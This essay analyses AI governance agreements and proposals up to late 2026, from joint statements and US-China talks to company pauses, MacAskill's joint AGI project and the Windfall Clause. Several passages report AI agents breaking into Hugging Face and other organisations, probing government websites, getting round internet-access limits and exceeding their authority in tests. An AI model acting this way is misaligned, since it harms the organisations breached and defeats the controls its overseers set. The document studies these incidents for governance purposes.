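No agreement has yet frozen the chips, data and engineers that give an AI developer its lead. Since 2023, people with opposed hopes for the future have signed several texts about the dangers of AI, but most required nothing of them. Companies stopped some of their work in 2026, mainly after their own AI systems had broken into other people's computers, but their rivals continued. The United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions, but did not settle what either promise means.

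| Date | Parties | What they agreed | What they left open | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Scientists, heads of AI companies and other public figures (*Statement on AI Risk*) | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | What to do about it | Nothing |
| September 2025 | Scientists, former heads of state and others (*Global Call for AI Red Lines*) | Governments should agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 | Which limits | Nothing |
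| October 2025 | Scientists, faith leaders, politicians and celebrities (*Statement on Superintelligence*) | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it | Who would impose the ban and who would decide when to lift it | Nothing |
| July 2026 | Staff of competing AI companies ("Pacing the Frontier") | Washington should support work on tools for pacing AI | Whether anyone should use the tools | Nothing |
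| September 2026 | The United States and China | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | What counts as an incident | No known mechanism |
| September 2026 | President Trump and six technology companies (White House Accord) | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company | How fast to develop AI | Publicity and the companies' own boards |
| November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | People should be involved in major military decisions that use AI | Which decisions are major and what involvement means | No known mechanism |

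### Naming a danger and choosing a remedy

Ray Kurzweil and Bill McKibben could both sign the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk because it takes no position on what AI is for. It also does not specify how to prevent extinction, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it without slowing their development of AI.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), launched during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do and on ways to enforce those limits. Its signatories didn't have to agree on a list of these limits. Shortly before the deadline, the two leading AI powers hadn't publicly defined either an AI incident or a red line.

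The superintelligence statement proposes a ban as a remedy, and the ban's terms imply part of a vision of the future. One condition for lifting it is a scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably". A successionist could accept "safely" but would object to "controllably", because the point of a worthy successor is that people no longer control it. The coalition, which ranged from Steve Bannon to Yoshua Bengio, could accept both words. The three company heads who signed the 2023 statement did not sign this one, which called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build.

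The staff letter of July 2026 calls only for research on how an AI pause would work, which people who want a pause and people who oppose one can both support. The signatories seem to have included both. The letter could still be useful, because a working method of slowing AI down would make any later agreement easier to check.

Companies also signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 despite disagreeing about how fast AI should be developed. Anthropic had just called for a slower pace and Meta had suggested that the industry didn't need one, but the accord's reported terms set no pace. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, though it has no legal force.

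### What the United States and China agreed

Washington and Beijing agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, starting from a shared worry that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse it, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Governments can share that worry without sharing an ideal. At their summit that month, the two also promised "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by it.

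China and the United States began talks on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the talks. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where China's State Council wrote "AI". This difference is harmless as long as both mean the same technology.

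Disagreement about the word "incident" would matter more. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it covers a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who will answer the messages. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed aims for the next meeting in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"). It said the two sides should define what counts as a major risk, decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that doesn't report them, and give more countries a voice. It argues that the two sides can't coordinate later unless they agree on what a major risk is.

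A hotline could be valuable even to governments that agree on nothing else. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion isn't a deliberate attack. The danger is realistic, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. Both governments would lose from a war that began with such a mistake. But a government that really had attacked would also call it an accident, so the hotline would need to carry more than assurances. Records of the agents' actions that the other side could examine would be harder to fake.

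The White House had said that the next exchange would take place by November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected it to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

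It is less clear whether the officials' dialogue met in November. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China-US AI dialogue begins") reported that the two sides had set it for the 27th, and a caption in a Caixin commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), still listed the meeting as due that month. No public account of the meeting seems to have followed. The known results of the November exchange are therefore the leaders' spoken understanding and a general promise, in the Chinese account of the summit, to cooperate more on AI.

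Even the leaders' understanding has little content so far. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When asked what they would be, he said the two leaders hadn't gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* ("Trump revealed what he discussed with Xi Jinping in private"). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent in 2024 when they affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That wasn't a formal agreement either, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions, so there are many more cases in which a government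 might want to make an exception.

Keeping a person involved is easy in peacetime, since no general wants to lose control of their weapons. It becomes harder when speed matters. If a human review takes five minutes and the enemy's system can choose a target in one, each side has a reason to shorten the review until the person only presses a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The United States announced its own Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Both armies could keep a person in every decision and still lose most of the protection that human review was meant to provide.

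Meanwhile, the competition continued. Three days before the leaders met, the American Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He was talking about cyberattacks. Four months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked another American company. If Chinese officials are equally sure that the danger comes from the other side, each government may conclude that it has to win the race, as the companies that trusted only their own engineers did.

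### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise before any of the year's major accidents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing more powerful models, had committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

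An unconditional pledge was hard to keep because, as in the earlier example of two rival developers, holding back while others race puts a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic also has a respectable argument for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead.

But the new condition works badly as a rule for the whole industry. Only one company at a time can be well ahead of all the others, so if every company adopted the rule, at most one would have to pause. In a close race none would have to, even though that is when companies are under the most pressure to cut precautions.

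Several pauses followed in the summer and autumn. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests.

| Company and time | What it stopped | What prompted this | What followed |
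|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face and concern about its new model's hacking abilities | It began releasing that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Its models' breaches of three organisations | It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
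| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that got round limits on internet access | It promised to resume only with further safeguards |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority | It shelved the release |

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the August dates, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's own measures. News agencies disagree about what prompted the September pause. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces it to an incident on 20 September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) connects it with agents that had probed American government websites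 over the summer. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) covers the cancelled release.

These pauses put OpenAI at a disadvantage, particularly the last one, when it gave up the launch of a new flagship model while its competitors were launching theirs. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access, within a week of OpenAI's broadest pause. No competitor is known to have paused because OpenAI did.

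The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of cooperation than they might seem. In the example of the two farmers behind a dyke, suppose that one farmer's own ditch bursts and floods his barn. He will repair it whatever his neighbour does. A company that has lost control of its agents is in much the same position, because it faces angry victims, investigators and worried customers. Since it has its own reasons to pause, its pause doesn't show whether a shared fear is reason enough to act.

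### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a joint effort by AI companies. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" without committing to anything. ANI (2026) reported both replies in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Altman's promise is the better evidence of cooperation, because an evaluator working inside a company can find things that the company would rather hide.

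By contrast, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. His position makes sense if the main danger is that a company will release a faulty product, because each company can deal with its own. It makes less sense if the danger is that competition makes everyone less careful, because a company that delays alone only falls behind. Amodei and Zuckerberg could therefore agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still disagree about whether companies should work together to prevent it.

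Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, later sounded more alarmed than Zuckerberg. In an essay on 22 November, quoted by VOA, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and wanted researchers to leave what he called the default path. Few human preservationists would disagree with this, but the quoted passages don't commit Meta to any change.

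The companies have coordinated least on speed, the part of Amodei's proposal that depends most on rivals. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. Amodei may still have been sincere, since a developer can want everyone to slow down without wanting to be the only one that does. But a developer that wanted credit for caution without slowing down would so far have behaved the same way, so an observer can't tell the two apart.

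Trump refused to slow down. By 14 September he was saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). On the day he signed the accord with the companies, he promised never to "stifle" the technology. After the Shenzhen summit he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but that he wouldn't accept any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

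These remarks show that Trump believes the United States is well ahead, though he accepts that AI has dangers and calls it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". A president who thinks the winner takes everything, and that his country is winning, will see little to gain from a deal that slows both sides down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks the same confidence makes Trump more willing to talk, because he feels secure enough to. That can make a hotline easier to agree on, but Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

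### Fear, lawsuits and rivals

A company may stop because it is frightened, expects to be sued, or wants to look responsible to customers and officials. OpenAI had all three reasons in September. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, and at the end of the month an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, was investigating the industry.

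An observer can learn little about a company's motives from its decision to pause after a public accident, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the probability of pausing after the Hugging Face attack was 95% for a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe and 80% for one that worried only about lawsuits and headlines. An observer who began with even odds between the two should then raise the probability of sincere fear only from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%.

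The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra gives an observer somewhat stronger evidence that OpenAI was frightened. OpenAI acted on its own test results, before customers had used the model. If a frightened company would have cancelled with 60% probability and one worried only about its reputation with 30%, the same observer should move from even odds to 67% that OpenAI was frightened. The change is still modest, because a model that exceeds its authority would also have been a commercial risk.

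People who sign a public warning alongside their opponents gain attention because the combination is surprising, and they risk little. The 2023 statement made the fear of extinction from AI respectable enough for company heads to express it together, which may have made later proposals easier to discuss. The signatures were not promises to accept a particular sacrifice, since nobody asked the signatories to make one.

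Competition is the easiest motive to identify, because companies and governments state it openly. Anthropic made its conditions for a pause depend partly on its rivals' progress. Bessent called the American lead a defence, and Trump called it the prize. In September OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, which would bind its competitors as well as itself. A company that feared a catastrophe would want such rules, but so would a large company that could comply more cheaply than a small one.

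The White House Accord will soon provide a better test. At a later meeting, the six companies each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* ("The White House sets deadlines for the AI companies that signed the accord"). By 31 January 2027, each must also have minimum standards for the internal controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, and an independent committee of its board must have met to review compliance. Companies of this size can easily afford to hire an auditor, but following the auditor's advice would cost them much more if the auditor objected to a new model in the same week that a competitor released one.

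## Proposals for agreements on transformative AI

The agreements that companies and governments have signed so far require little of them. Several researchers have described what more demanding ones might contain. William MacAskill has proposed a global convention on AI and, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a joint project to build AGI. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) ask AI companies to promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Eric Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) describes how one great power could pressure another into a deal that benefits both. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) look for safety research that rivals could do together. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines AI agents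 that negotiate for ordinary people.

| Proposal | Who must agree | What they give up | What they get | How others check | What happens if one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global convention | The United States, then any country that also pauses | A month of frontier AI development | Less risk of theft or attack, and a say in new treaties | Proof of the pause, by a method still to be chosen | It loses its delegates, though nothing binds the United States |
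| Joint AGI project | The United States and eight allies, then others | Large training runs outside the project | Profits, chips and votes | Oversight of large training runs | It loses AI-related trade |
| Windfall Clause | Each company separately | Part of any extremely large profit | Goodwill and perhaps a calmer society | Its accounts | Others can try to enforce the contract |
| Coercive cooperation | Two great powers | The attempt to dominate | Security and a share of abundance | Monitoring of weapons | The other arms again |
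| Joint safety research | Governments, companies or universities | Some secrecy | Tools and standards that both trust | Open development of the tools | The joint work stops |
| AI-assisted bargaining | People and companies under one legal system | Whatever they trade | Payment or a concession | Automatic monitoring | It loses its deposit and reputation, or goes to court |

### A month to write the rules

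In January 2026, Forethought published MacAskill's plan for an international convention at the start of an "intelligence explosion", when AI begins to speed up research dramatically, including research on AI itself. A panel of experts, guided by technical and economic measures, would announce that this point had arrived. The United States would then keep an earlier promise to pause frontier AI development for a month and host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal AI models. The delegates would draft treaties on issues including AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds.

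If the United States paused for a month and China didn't, the United States would still be ahead as long as its lead was longer than a month. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, in which case the pause would use up about a seventh of the lead.

The convention depends on people being able to postpone choosing an ideal, but they can do so only until it meets. The human preservationist and the successionist would then have a month to agree on the rights of digital minds, whereas American and Soviet negotiators needed six years to agree on a partial nuclear test ban. MacAskill expects delegates to have AI advisers, to do much of the drafting beforehand and to extend the pause if necessary. But settling more questions beforehand would reduce the benefit of waiting for better advice.

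A government that doubts there will ever be an intelligence explosion might also promise a great deal because it expects never to have to keep its promises. It might then try to withdraw as soon as it saw that its forecast was wrong.

### One project in place of a race

MacAskill's joint project would put AGI development under one organisation. He models it on Intelsat, which governments founded in the 1960s to run a global system of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later.

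Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations only if the project approved and could check that the model wasn't learning to automate AI research. Countries outside the project that observed this limit would receive part of its profits, access to some of its models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. In a companion note, Forethought argues for restricting only the most dangerous abilities while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation, though it is uncertain whether this is technically possible.

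The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, and so could any four of the other eight founders. But MacAskill's draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. The United States would then need another 15% of the votes, which it could get from newer members even if every other founder objected.

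Enforcement also counts as a major decision, so the other members couldn't vote to punish the United States. MacAskill proposes physical safeguards instead. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt its finished models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use a model unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

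MacAskill's treaty would be interim, and its members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the project also aims to build superintelligence eventually, which a human preservationist may not want anyone to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers governments a draft treaty to stop it instead. That treaty relies much more heavily on shared fear being reason enough to act, since its main benefit is avoiding the danger. MacAskill's treaty also offers profits and chips, and would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He would accept AGI arriving sooner if its developers had more control over it, so people who fear the same catastrophe could support opposite treaties.

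### Promising the winnings in advance

The Windfall Clause addresses the premise that some deal is better for everyone. Under the clause, a company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a schedule that works like an income tax.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
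|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

In 2019, a company with a 1% chance of such profits could have made this promise at an expected cost of about $650 million, after discounting future payments at 10% a year. That was about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. American courts generally judge a company's spending by what its managers could expect at the time, so O'Keefe and colleagues think the promise would be legal even if it later became very expensive. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually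 brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

The promise is cheap only while a company thinks it is unlikely to succeed. By the same calculation, a company that gave itself a 20% chance of success would face an expected cost of about $13 billion. Companies that think they are close to transformative AI therefore have much less reason to sign than they had in 2019.

Governments could tax windfall profits instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better. But a company can sign without waiting for a political majority, and the money can cross borders more easily than most tax revenue. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies will exploit loopholes or refuse to pay, and they don't claim that good drafting would solve this.

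Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, consider what else countries could share. Chips and expertise would help poorer countries build AI that suited their own aims, but could also spread dangerous abilities. Access to finished models is easier to provide, but can leave a country dependent on a foreign supplier. Money lets recipients choose what to buy, but gives them no say in how others develop AI. A preservationist could use it to protect a homeland, but not to restore human control of the world if it were lost.

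Clare and colleagues suggest making access conditional on safety standards, and argue that sharing the gains could make losing a race less frightening. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability run a 37.5% risk of disaster if each values its rival's success at 0.2 and the maximum capability is 1. If a guaranteed share of the gains raises that value to 0.5, both choose full safety. But a share of the gains would do little to reduce enmity between teams that hate what the other would do if it won.

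### Pressing a rival into a good deal

Drexler thinks great powers could escape an AI arms race by using AI to build much better defences. Neither side would then have to trust the other or share the other's ideals. In his example, mutual cooperation is worth 95 to each side. If only one side seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each faces a gamble somewhere between those extremes.

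Drexler believes that states with enough mutual confidence would cooperate, but under the payoffs he assigns, each side still gets 100 for cheating a cooperative rival and 95 for cooperating. Suppose that detecting cheating in time leads to an arms race worth 0 on average. Cheating is then worth 100 × (1 − d), where d is the chance of detection in time, so cooperation is better if d is above 5%. If a state valued cooperation at only 60, perhaps because it wanted to recover sacred territory, d would have to exceed 40%.

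Governments may not try this because they don't know that strong defences are possible, because their armed forces plan to win, or because they distrust each other. A state that knows such defences are possible could pressure its rival, which Drexler calls coercive cooperation. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise of punishment that may also hurt the punisher, whereas a warning describes what will follow naturally from the other side's choice. One state might warn that an uncontrolled race could destroy both, and that it will have to arm itself if its rival refuses to cooperate.

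This proposal resembles the robber's offer less than an ordinary ultimatum does, because the pressure is meant to produce something that helps both sides. But the state giving the warning creates part of the danger with its own weapons, so its rival could reasonably ask it to slow down first. The proposal also depends on AI making defence stronger than attack, which nobody has shown.

### What rivals can study together

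During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. For this kind of cooperation, both sides must fear the same accident, but they don't have to agree about the future.

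Bucknall and colleagues look for similar opportunities in AI. They ask whether joint work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or allow sabotage. They conclude that it is easier to cooperate on verification methods and shared protocols than on research infrastructure and tests of AI models. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. Testers, however, may have to reveal a technique for getting the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use it to improve its own.

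Joint work on verification has its own dangers, since a partner might hide a flaw in the monitoring system and use it to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying people to find flaws. They also propose a common definition of an AI incident, which Washington and Beijing will need for their reporting channel to be useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares work of this kind to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for customers. It cites Bucknall and colleagues but presents joint evaluation of risks more optimistically than they do.

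Joint research on inspection methods is probably the easiest proposal to start, because either side can stop without giving its rival a decisive advantage. The research would not limit anyone's AI, but it could produce the methods needed to check compliance with a limit.

### AI agents that bargain for people

Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were easy. Suppose driving down a street is worth €5 to a delivery company and the fumes do €3 of harm to a child with asthma. If the family has a right to clean air, the company can pay them €4 and both gain. Today, negotiating this would take more effort than it is worth, but personal AI agents might do it instantly.

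If the company has a right to use the street instead, the truck still comes, but the family gets nothing. Krier accepts that society must choose such starting rights and that bargaining can't do it. Most of the dispute between the preservationist and the successionist is over these rights. If anyone may create artificial successors, the preservationist has to pay people not to, but if everyone has a right to a future under human control, the successionist has to buy everyone's consent.

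Krier also says that agents can't put a price on a pathogen that could destroy civilisation. He leaves such risks to the state, which must also enforce the bargains. His proposal therefore assumes that people have already agreed on what to avoid. It helps less between states, because no higher authority can enforce their contracts. Even within a state, those in power can break their promises, though Krier hopes that automatic auditing will make this harder.

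Rich people could also gain an advantage by having better agents. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, notes that results will depend partly on how capable each agent is. Krier suggests public vouchers so that everyone can have an agent. The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* announced a small trial for June 2026 in a temporary village in California, where about 150 people were likely to be present at a time. Agents would propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. Even a successful trial would provide little evidence about bargaining between hostile governments.

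### An agreement between two states

A hypothetical agreement can combine parts of these proposals. Suppose that the human preservationist's view prevails in one state and the successionist's in another. Each state has a leading AI company, and both states and both companies sign the agreement.

| Clause | What it requires | Why the preservationist state accepts | Why the successionist state accepts |
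|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training run above 10²⁷ operations unless both states approve | It fears losing control of AI | It fears extinction, or a successor that feels nothing |
| Inspection | Each state may count the other's AI chips and question company staff | It wants proof that its rival is complying | It wants the same proof |
| Shared gains | Both companies follow the Windfall Clause schedule | It could still protect human communities if it fell behind | It could still support artificial minds if it fell behind |
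| Leaving | Six months' notice, with inspections continuing | It would have time to respond | It would have time to respond |
| Review | After five years, the states decide whether to keep the limit | It expects to renew the limit | It expects to lift it |

The companies give up their largest training runs and part of any enormous profit. In return, neither has to fear that the other will overtake it by taking more risks. If a company breaks the limit on training runs, its own government can withdraw its licence to operate large data centres.

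The parties can agree to the first four clauses without sharing an ideal. The limit is a number of operations, so they don't have to agree on whether humans should control AI forever. As an example of how the gains would be shared, suppose world output is $200 trillion and the two companies make $10 trillion and $1 trillion. Under the schedule, they owe a total of about $1.63 trillion, nearly all of it from the first company. If a third goes to each state and a third to the rest of the world, each share is about $540 billion. Each state can spend its share on its own ideal.

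The review clause has to specify what happens if the states disagree after five years, and either default favors one of them. Suppose that keeping the limit is worth 0.8 to the preservationist state and 0.3 to the successionist one, while letting it lapse is worth 0.2 and 0.7. They could also make a new deal with a combined value of 1.4, in which either can transfer value to the other one for one. If they split the gains from that deal equally, the preservationist state gets 0.95 and the successionist one 0.45 when the default is to keep the limit, and these payoffs are reversed when the default is to let it lapse.

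| If they can't agree | Preservationist state's value after bargaining | Successionist state's value after bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| The limit continues | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| The limit lapses | 0.45 | 0.95 |

A race is worth 0.3 to each state, so both should prefer the agreement, whichever default it includes. But they will argue about the default as if it were a choice between their ideals. They could relax the limit gradually or let a panel decide, but then they would have to agree on the pace or the panel's members. Leaving the default blank wouldn't help, because nobody would have authority to continue the limit and it would probably lapse.

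### If one side gains more

Governments often care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with a rival. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 to one state and 5 to the other, and the first state counts each unit its rival gains as a loss of w. It then values the agreement at 3 − 5w and refuses if w is above 0.6. If the second state hands over one unit, both gain 4, and each accepts if its own w is below 1. Dividing the gains more evenly can therefore make an agreement acceptable to both, unless one side minds its rival's gain at least as much as it values its own.

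Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, a kind of coordination game, rather than an ordinary contest for advantage. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a race would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. This is convincing for governments that believe in both risks, but a government that expects superintelligence to be decisive and easy to control may still prefer to race.

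### If one side cheats

In the earlier example of two rival developers, each valued a compromise at 0.6 and racing alone at 0.7, so each had a reason to cheat. Inspections can change that by revealing the cheating in time for the other side to rejoin the race. Suppose the cheater then has a 90% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 50% because both are racing. Cheating is then worth only 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.46 if it is caught in time. If the chance of that is above about 42%, cheating is worse on average than keeping to the compromise.

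The incentive to comply also depends on the terms. A state that expected only 0.45 from the agreement, as one of the two might after the review, would do slightly better by cheating even if it were certain to be caught.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that an agreement may be more stable if both sides can restart quickly, because the first to leave then gains less of an advantage. But if even a small head start were decisive, being able to restart quickly wouldn't help.

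*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification. As an illustration, if each layer independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance. That chance would be lower if one trick could defeat several layers.

A fixed limit on computing operations also weakens as methods improve. If the number of operations needed for a given result halved each year, a training run at the limit would achieve after five years what would take 32 times as many operations today. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and they could disagree about each reduction.

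### If control falls into too few hands

An organisation that can stop everyone else from building AGI could abuse that power. MacAskill shares this worry, but he thinks a coalition of democracies is safer than a single government, because few democratic leaders want to become dictators and several of them would have to want this for the coalition to abuse its power. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting dictatorship, the chance that most of them did would be less than one in a thousand.

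However, that calculation gives each leader one vote. In MacAskill's project the American president would control 52% of the votes, so for ordinary decisions the chance would still be 10%. The safeguards against American control are the founders' votes on major decisions, the shutdown switches and the divided models. These safeguards would have to work against a country that has half the data centres on its territory and by far the largest army.

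Regulated private companies would spread power more widely, but they would keep racing one another. The hypothetical agreement leaves two states and two companies in control, and these four could monitor one another but could also act together against everyone else.

### People outside the agreement

MacAskill calls his list of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control. Countries that supply chips or chipmaking machines can demand a place by threatening to withhold them, but most countries have no comparable leverage.

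Money alone would be poor compensation. In the invented agreement, $540 billion shared among the 6.5 billion people outside the two states would come to about $83 each. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* adds that most countries aren't ready to use the most advanced systems, so offering access wouldn't be enough either. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) propose combining payments with technology and training while preventing the spread of dangerous abilities. *Voice and Access in AI* recommends more practical first steps, such as expanding internet connections, and ways for these countries to take part in decisions.

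Digital minds would have no representation even if every country did. MacAskill's convention would at least have their rights on its agenda. The hypothetical agreement would let both companies create as many digital minds as they liked, provided that no single training run exceeded the limit.
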